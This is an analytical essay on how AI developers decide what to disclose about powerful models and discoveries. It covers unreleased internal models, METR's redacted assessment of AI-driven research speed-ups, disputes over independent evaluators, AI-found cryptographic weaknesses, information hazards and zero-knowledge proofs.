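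The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. The Commission publishes a list of models with systemic risk, subject to commercial confidentiality. Rivals would learn from an entry on the list that a large model exists and roughly the least computing it took, but not what it can do. The Act's preamble says that the duties should not apply to a developer's own model if it serves purely internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that this exception covers a model it uses only for research.

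### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for securing critical software. The model's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its tests, calls it Anthropic's most capable model so far and reports a "striking leap" in benchmark scores. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of the card, Anthropic restricted access because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself, which would help attackers as well as defenders.

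Rivals therefore learned in April that a language model could do this, and they could tell from the scores roughly how large the improvement was. They did not learn how Anthropic had trained the model, and they could not distil it unless one of the partners gave them access.

Some people doubted that Anthropic had needed Mythos Preview to find the software flaw it used as its flagship example. *Dumbo Could Already Fly*, which makes the same complaint about OpenAI's Erdős result, says that existing models could reproduce the find if somebody searched thoroughly enough. Its writer thinks Mythos Preview was probably a real step forward, but that the find was also partly due to Anthropic spending heavily on a search that few others had bothered to make.

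The essay doesn't describe how the reproduction was done, and the details matter. Suppose a program has 1,000 files, one of which contains a serious flaw. An older model recognises the flaw half the time when shown the right file, but also raises a false alarm on one in ten of the others. Tested on the right file alone, it looks half as good as a perfect model. Run on the whole program, it raises about 100 false alarms and has an even chance of flagging the real flaw, and somebody has to check every alarm. A fair comparison would give the old and new models the same program, the same budget and no hint about where to look. Anyone who repeats the search after an announcement at least knows that there is something to find.

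If the essay is right, though, the announcement helped rivals more than it would have otherwise. A developer whose current model already has most of the skill can start searching as soon as it learns that searching is worthwhile, while a developer with a weaker model has to train a better one first.

The first claims that others had caught up came within months. On 15 August, 130 days after the announcement, a blogger at ai.rud.is wrote that, in his opinion, GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, was as capable as Mythos 5. Anthropic had rated Mythos 5 only modestly above Mythos Preview at hacking. Fasano and colleagues gave a more cautious estimate of five months, and Barry gave one of six to seven. Kimi K3 was still far behind in July.

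Open-weight models have been about four to seven months behind on skills that anyone could buy, such as o1's reasoning. Withholding Mythos Preview therefore doesn't seem to have delayed followers much, which suggests that lack of access to the model wasn't what held them back. But this is one case, and followers might have arrived sooner if they had been able to train on its answers. The restriction was also meant to give defenders time to repair software before attackers had the same tool, and a few months are useful for that.

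### A model nobody outside can use

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that it had a stronger internal model, called only Model 2, and no plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) notes that the company publishes these reports every three to six months. This one covered events only up to 15 July, so readers learned of Model 2 at least a month after Anthropic had it.

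Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes Anthropic's description of Model 2, which the company had not released, as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's in-house version of Epoch's capabilities index, or about a month's progress. The gap was larger on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, where Model 2 scored 62.8%, Mythos Preview 54.8% and Mythos 5 50.3%. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic had specialised Model 2 for internal work, and lists other possible reasons for holding it back, including that a release might speed up rivals.

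The scores are a small existence proof that a model can get better at AI research while hardly improving on general tests. They don't show other developers how to do this, and since nobody outside Anthropic can use Model 2, rivals have to trust Anthropic that the scores are accurate.

Anthropic could have said nothing, and that possibility worries people who study internal deployment, meaning a developer's own use of a model it has not released. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, argue that companies will use the most advanced future systems internally before anyone else has them, which makes internal deployment a main source of both the benefits and the risks. Bengio and Stix (2025), in *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us*, call this internal and often private development a serious threat to society. After the Mythos Preview announcement,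 Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, told Fortune (2026) that governments need "an agency really in charge of overseeing these kinds of decisions", like the US Food and Drug Administration, because private companies should not make such decisions alone.

Their concern is public safety, but hiding a model also affects how long rivals take to catch up. A model that helps with research lets its developer build the next one sooner. Rivals who don't know the model exists have no reason to respond while the developer's lead grows.

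### METR's redacted assessment

Anthropic has published some of its own figures on how much such models speed up research, including in *When AI builds itself*. It also let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examine internal data about models, computing and staffing for 11 weeks between August and October 2026 and interview roughly 15 employees.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's conclusion was narrower and applied to well-specified tasks, where it is easy to tell whether a model has succeeded. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, explains that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 with other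 companies' models included. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance.

Readers could not check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it listed important evidence that it could not discuss. Some items were hard even to describe without revealing them. METR wrote that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so that evidence might not have settled the matter.

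Anthropic tried to release feasibility knowledge and withhold design knowledge, but it also revealed some knowledge of direction. A rival that reads the assessment learns that AI assistance can speed up research a good deal, that the gain doesn't come simply from buying more chips, and that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the gain from growing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, the part a rival could have used to plan its own research.

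An outside evaluator also makes the news more believable. In the search model, a doubtful firm may ignore a claim from an unreliable announcer but start work after hearing it from a reliable one. Evaluators who have seen a company's data should be more credible than the company itself. OpenAI would have gained little from the news because, according to Mowshowitz, it had been saying much the same about its own research, but a company still deciding whether to spend heavily on AI research agents could have gained more.

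The wording of an announcement can also hide how far a developer has got. Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but said Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The difference between "nearly two" and "not yet two" would not have changed how a rival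 acted, but it mattered more to anyone trying to hold Anthropic to its own safety policy.

Keeping models unreleased can hide a trend in the same way. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its old rate. That argument no longer holds when Anthropic's internal models are included, and the estimated speed-up rises from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

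### The dispute over what evaluators may publish

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI promised "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October that in private talks the two companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two people familiar with the discussions.

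The companies were worried about losing trade secrets, especially through evaluators who work inside their offices and might take what they learn to a competitor. One proposal was for company staff to watch the evaluators work. Another was to bar anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at a second at the same time. Such rules protect the companies' methods, which an evaluator could remember even if the published report left them out.

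*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to sources, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over publication until at least 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to review and approve reports by new evaluators until they understood its models. OpenAI denied wanting a veto over entire reports, and said that it normally cuts confidential details and lets evaluators disclose the cuts when they are large.

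Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. The company said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive.

A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that secrets and safety findings can overlap, so it can be hard to cut the secrets and keep the findings. For example, a record of how much faster a new training method improves a model would help the public judge how soon dangerous abilities might arrive, but rivals would also learn from it which method to try.

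Evaluators can leak information unintentionally, because each one gives thieves another target. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its systems that year. In March, somebody stole a key that gave access to public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its servers and tried and failed to reach internal data through an access point that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive in either case, and it has since spent more on security.

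### How long a secret can last

Gopher, which DeepMind kept quiet for a year, is the best evidence that secrecy can hold. DeepMind was a research laboratory owned by a rich company, and it did not need to sell the model or use it to raise money. More recently, an internal Claude model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis ten days before Anthropic told the public, and Anthropic's staff may have used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it.

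A hidden model is easier to keep secret if few people know about it. If each of them has a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting it slip in a given month, the chance of a leak within six months is 26% with 50 people, and a leak is practically certain with 2,000. Anthropic does not limit such knowledge to a small group. According to its risk report on Mythos Preview, it used the model heavily for coding and for generating data, and let its technical employees in general read the text it had redacted from the public version of the report. A developer could keep a model to a few dozen people, but then it would lose much of the benefit of having one.

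A leak also has to be believed, and the AI industry produces so many exaggerated claims that a true one can pass unnoticed. Mowshowitz complains that people inside the companies had been "shouting from the rooftops" about how fast research was moving. Six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic had published an estimate that AI was speeding up its progress by a factor of at least 1.5. Yet METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of no more than 1.3. If some of the best-informed outsiders discounted true statements that anyone could read, a competitor could easily do the same with a rumour.

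A developer that hides its best model gives up the money it could earn by selling it. It can use the model to improve the products it does sell, but then rivals see those products improving unusually fast. Reuters describes both Anthropic and OpenAI as seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock market listings, and neither could easily justify such a price while hiding what its technology can do. Researchers choosing an employer want some sign that they would be joining the leader, and those who leave take what they know to their next job. Under laws such as SB 53, officials also learn about internal risks, though the developer doesn't have to tell its competitors.

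These pressures mostly make it harder to hide that something is possible, because buyers, investors and new recruits want to know what a model can do but don't need the training recipe. A developer like Anthropic or OpenAI can therefore expect to keep a new capability quiet for weeks or a few months, and to protect its method for longer, until staff leave or somebody else works it out. That estimate is based only on secrets that eventually came out, so it leaves out any model a company may have kept hidden for two years.

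## What should be disclosed when the fact itself helps rivals?

A developer that could keep a discovery quiet for a few months still has to decide whether it should. Silence protects its lead over rivals, but other people may need the same information to protect themselves. The usual term for this kind of problem, "information hazard", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines it as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable somebody to cause it.

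Bostrom sorts these hazards partly by how detailed the information is. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a hydrogen bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that is dangerous even without details, such as the idea that a chain reaction might power a bomb. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a dangerous idea that is already public. A would-be attacker has many options and can learn from experts' alarm which one to look into.

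Publishing a blueprint shows rivals how to design a technology, whereas disclosing only the idea shows them that it is feasible and perhaps which direction to take. Drawing attention to a technology mostly gives them a motive to pursue it. In a 1999 memo, Osama bin Laden's deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed biological weapons only after its enemies repeatedly expressed concern about how easy they were to make. The group started a programme, but the warnings had not removed the practical obstacles, and no evidence has emerged that it ever produced a usable weapon.

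Hiding an idea can also backfire, because, as Bostrom notes, an adversary who discovers the attempt may conclude that the idea is valuable. Flerov drew roughly that conclusion in 1942 from the missing physics papers.

### Attackers, defenders and the time a repair takes

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe ask when publishing research helps people prevent misuse more than it helps people commit it. The answer depends on whether each side can use the knowledge and would have got it anyway, whether a remedy exists, and how long the remedy takes to reach everyone who needs it. A software company can often send a repair to millions of machines within days, so security researchers commonly publish a flaw after giving the company time to fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers against adopting that custom without checking that it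 fits. Some misuses of AI exploit people and institutions, which can't be patched the way software can.

A rough calculation shows how much the repair time matters. Suppose defenders need D months after a warning to replace a weak system, and an attacker who hears the news needs A months to exploit it. Announcing the weakness then leaves the system exposed for D − A months. If the discoverer says nothing, the system is exposed only if an attacker finds the weakness unaided, but in that case the defenders start late and are exposed for at least D months. Announcing gives less exposure on average if

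chance that an attacker finds it unaided > (D − A) / D

If defenders need 24 months to finish the repair and attackers need 18, announcing is better when that chance is above 25%. If the repair takes 48 months, the chance has to be above 62.5%. If defenders can finish within 18 months, they should always get the warning.

The formula understates the risk of silence because it assumes that defenders notice an attack at once, when they might not notice for years. It also overstates the risk of announcing because it assumes that some attacker is sure to follow up the news.

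### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 two teams of virologists submitted papers showing that H5N1 bird flu could become transmissible through the air between mammals. Ron Fouchier led one team, in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other, in Wisconsin. H5N1 rarely infected people, but more than half of those with confirmed infections had died. Some experts had doubted that it could ever cause a pandemic.

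The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended in December 2011 that the journals print the conclusions without the methods and details that would let others repeat the work. It also recommended that scientists and officials with a good reason to see the rest get it privately. The board wanted to release feasibility knowledge, which health officials could use to argue for vaccines and surveillance, and withhold design knowledge. It could hardly have withheld feasibility knowledge, because Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta that September.

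The plan failed because nobody had a way to decide who should see the missing parts, or to send them to foreign laboratories without running into export controls and public records law. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting concluded that it would be better to publish the papers in full after a delay. At the end of March the advisory board reviewed revised versions and reversed itself, voting unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. The majority thought that the revised papers would not immediately help anyone do harm, and that the details could help countries watch for dangerous strains. Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, complained afterwards that officials had arranged the March meeting to produce that result. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

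Both papers came out in full, so we can't tell whether redaction would have delayed anybody. The argument for redaction was weaker than it would be for a company's product, because the laboratories tracking the virus wanted the details that the board proposed to remove.

### What the AI companies found in cryptography

AI companies have since faced the same choice over cryptographic weaknesses. They could describe a weakness openly when it threatened nobody. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) explained attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, and on a reduced version of AES, a common cipher, neither of which affected any system in use.

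On 2 December 2026, US security agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but did not say which. The agencies added that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The same day, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, told the owners of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer codes designed to withstand quantum computers. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the advice (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

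Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses "in the underlying mathematics" while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government. The weaknesses did not affect the US post-quantum standards and were no immediate threat to the public. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They also said they would finish moving their own systems to post-quantum codes in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

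Rivals could learn even from this careful statement that two companies with different models had succeeded. The discovery was therefore probably not a fluke, and a third company with a model of similar strength could reasonably expect to repeat it. Withholding the dates makes sense because rivals could use them to work out which generation of model had been good enough.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies and the government had been discussing the matter in secret for months, since the summer. At least three developers, including Google to a lesser extent, had described unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, VandeHei writes, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly for fear that China would steal it. It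 is unclear whether all of them paused.

The joint statement mentions no pause. On 7 December, Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that the agency was considering sweeping limits on AI-powered cryptography research. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), however, the security researcher Christopher Soghoian cites Reuters as reporting that the NSA had already shut the work down and had proposed rules for whatever continues, including security clearances and a "first look" at findings.

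### How long the missing details stayed missing

The agencies named no algorithm, but an outsider identified a likely one the same day. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Filippo Valsorda (2026), who maintains a widely used encryption library, wrote that the common 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had believed. In its technical guidance, the NSA had told operators to look for certain algorithms it does not approve. The list included these curves, which are one of the two main tools for protecting web traffic, but not RSA, the other. The NSA also allowed RSA and a larger curve as stopgaps. Valsorda inferred that the attack would run on ordinary computers, because the news had come from AI companies and nobody had mentioned an advance in quantum computers.

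Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure. Earlier NSA guidance had already specified the larger curve and long RSA keys, so he would have expected them in the new document with or without an attack. This is a good objection, because if the agency would have written the same list either way, the list is no evidence about which system is weak. But it doesn't explain why, as Valsorda noticed, the NSA also accepted a mixed system, part old and part new, that it had previously advised against. That suggests the agency was in a hurry, but it doesn't show which curve the agency was worried about.

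Other hints followed. Matthew Prince, whose company Cloudflare had received a briefing, posted that people should assume anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected (quoted in Tsai, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, 2026). According to Soghoian, the security expert Bruce Schneier then heard from a source he trusted that one of the 256-bit curves was "broken", a word cryptographers use more loosely than the public does. By 5 December, the mathematician John Cook was asking how strong such curves would be if the rumours were true (*Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, 2026).

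None of this confirms the guess, but if it is right, the redaction kept the method secret while readers worked out the direction within a few days. A laboratory with a strong model and a long list of codes to attack would now know where to begin.

Defenders needed that information too. A bank can't decide what to replace first without knowing which code is weak. Soghoian argues that people were panicking because they lacked solid information, and that a rushed replacement costs more than a planned one and can take down important systems. Constantin (2026) reported in *Prince* that Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic curves, was at a two-year low while people were guessing. Its price may have fallen for other reasons.

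Still, most defenders could act on the warning without knowing the method, because the replacement codes already existed. This is the main difference from the H5N1 papers. The official advice was an attempt to shorten D. Under an order from June 2026, federal agencies had until 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange keys, until 2031 to change digital signatures and until 2035 to finish everything. The NSA also warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted messages now to read later. No later repair can protect those messages, which makes an early warning more valuable than the formula suggests.

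### Proving a claim without explaining it

The public had to take the companies' word for all this, although cryptographers have known since the 1980s how to prove a claim without revealing why it is true. Shafi Goldwasser helped invent these methods, called zero-knowledge proofs.

Wellerstein, the nuclear historian, explains the idea with the children's puzzle *Where's Waldo?*, in which the reader looks for one man on a crowded page. One player has found Waldo and the other insists he isn't there. The first player cuts a Waldo-shaped hole in a large sheet of paper and lays the sheet over the page so that only Waldo shows. The doubter sees him but learns nothing about where on the page he is.

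Wellerstein (2016) points out in *Secrecy, verification, and purposeful ignorance* that a cheat could defeat the Waldo trick. While the doubter looked away, the cheat could put the sheet over another page or slip a small printed Waldo under the hole. The trick is complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the other side, but a real zero-knowledge proof must also be sound, meaning that a dishonest prover can almost never do so.

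In many zero-knowledge proofs, the verifier guards against false claims by asking the prover questions the prover can't predict. Suppose a colour-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him, and a friend says that they differ. He puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, brings them out again and asks her whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, she is right every time. If she is bluffing, she has a one-in-two chance each time, so her chance of getting 20 answers right is about one in a million (1 in 2^20). After 20 right answers, he is sure that the balls differ but still doesn't know which one is red.

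Physicists have adapted the idea to arms control, where an inspector needs to know that a sealed can holds a real warhead without learning its design. In one scheme, the detectors start with the complement of the pattern a real warhead would add, so a real warhead leaves an almost blank reading that reveals nothing about its shape. The method suits warheads because everybody already knows that they exist and work, so only the design is secret.

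When a discovery is new, the claim may be as sensitive as the method. Google met this problem in March 2026, when its quantum researchers estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) could break 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography in minutes. No such machine exists yet. Google withheld the quantum circuits for the attack and published a zero-knowledge proof that it had circuits of the stated size and that they passed a large set of tests. The number of qubits also depends on assumptions about how often the hardware makes errors, which the proof did not cover. In April the security company Trail of Bits found bugs in the program behind the proof and used them to forge a proof that it had a better circuit. Google fixed the bugs, which did not affect its scientific estimate.

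A sound zero-knowledge proof shows that something can be done without revealing how. A laboratory that doubted whether anyone could break a code might ignore a press release, but it would have no reason to ignore a proof. Anthropic and OpenAI's vague statement leaves such a laboratory with some doubt, which is useful if the aim is to keep others from starting.

A complete attack is easier to verify. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that anyone can run the code for such an attack and watch it recover keys and sign messages. The attacker could also keep the code private and prove that the attack works by signing a message with a key that a sceptic had made. A partial attack, which reduces the computation needed to break a cryptographic scheme but not enough to make breaking it practical, is harder to check and usually needs experts. If VandeHei is right that the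 companies had not cracked encryption, they could not have offered such a simple demonstration.

### Five ways to disclose a discovery

The table compares what a discoverer can do with a finding that could help defenders and attackers alike.

| Policy | Who gets a warning | Who gains most | Who can check the claim | What happens if it leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | Everyone | Whoever can use the method fastest | Any expert | Nothing is left to leak |
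| Delay, then publish | A chosen few, then everyone | Defenders who hear early | A few experts at first | Everyone else loses the protection of the delay |
| Tell governments only | Officials | Government defenders, and government spies | Officials and people they clear | The public learns late and from a stranger |
| Publish the fact, redact the method | Everyone, perhaps vaguely | Defenders with a replacement ready, and rivals who had doubted it was possible | Insiders, or anyone if there is a zero-knowledge proof | Attackers get the method before defenders have finished |
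| Say nothing | Nobody | The discoverer, and anyone who finds it independently | Nobody outside | Attackers can strike people who had no warning |

These policies can be used in sequence. The AI companies told the government first and then joined it in publishing a redacted warning. The US government also used redaction in the 1945 Smyth Report.

Delaying a public announcement helps only the people warned before it. Suppose defenders need 24 months from their warning to finish (D), attackers need 18 months from the public announcement (A), and the discoverer warns the largest banks six months before everyone else. The banks finish in month 24, when the first attacker is ready. Everyone else gets the warning in month 6 and finishes in month 30, so they are exposed for six months, the same as with no delay. If the secret leaks to attackers on the first day, the banks are exposed for six months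 and the others for twelve.

Telling only the government carries a different risk, because the NSA might want to exploit a weakness as well as fix it. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about these weaknesses. The United States has a formal procedure for deciding whether to reveal a flaw or keep it for spying, and he thinks it is biased. He wants officials to brief outside cryptographers and let them talk about it, and he wants NIST, the civilian standards agency, to speak for the government instead of the NSA.

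### Secrecy, openness and a rival who may not be there

Secrecy is the only policy that a discoverer can later reverse, because it can't take back what it has published. News is also becoming easier to act on. In September 2026 a false rumour about two mathematical prizes was enough to make OpenAI set its agents to work, and a laboratory that hears of a weakness in a code could do the same. When replacing a system takes years, the first months of secrecy may be very valuable.

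Goldwasser welcomes closer cooperation with security agencies and calls responsible disclosure essential when people need time to respond (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). But she distinguishes caution about publishing a discovery from slowing the research that leads to it. People trust a code because many experts have tried to break it and failed, so less research would give them less reason to trust it. She also argues that no one can assume mathematics will stay inside one country or a handful of laboratories.

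Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as *Fortune* disclosed beside her article. Anthropic and OpenAI, which quote her approvingly, would like to continue their own research. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but it depends on an adversary who would make the same discoveries while the Americans held back. Neither her article nor the joint statement offers evidence that any particular adversary is close to making them.

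Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb, but Germany scaled back its nuclear effort in 1942 and never came close to building one. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, left when he learned late in 1944 that the Germans had given up, but almost all of his colleagues stayed. German secrecy helped keep the Americans racing because, for most of the war, they could not see how little the Germans had done, though a real German lead would have been just as hard to see.

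If no rival is close, American research creates the danger it is meant to anticipate, because rivals can steal what it finds. A pause would then make sense, along with better security. If a rival is close, defenders would learn of the next weakness from an attack during a pause. Two companies made their discoveries separately, which makes it more likely that a rival is close, at least if it has a comparable model. Followers have recently been about four to seven months behind on hacking skills, counting from the leaders' announcements. They may need longer to match models that the companies have not released, or less time if they steal them.

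A pause is also more useful if defenders use the time. Anthropic and OpenAI know exactly what they found and have strong reasons to hurry, but they still expect to need until the first half of 2027 to change their own systems.
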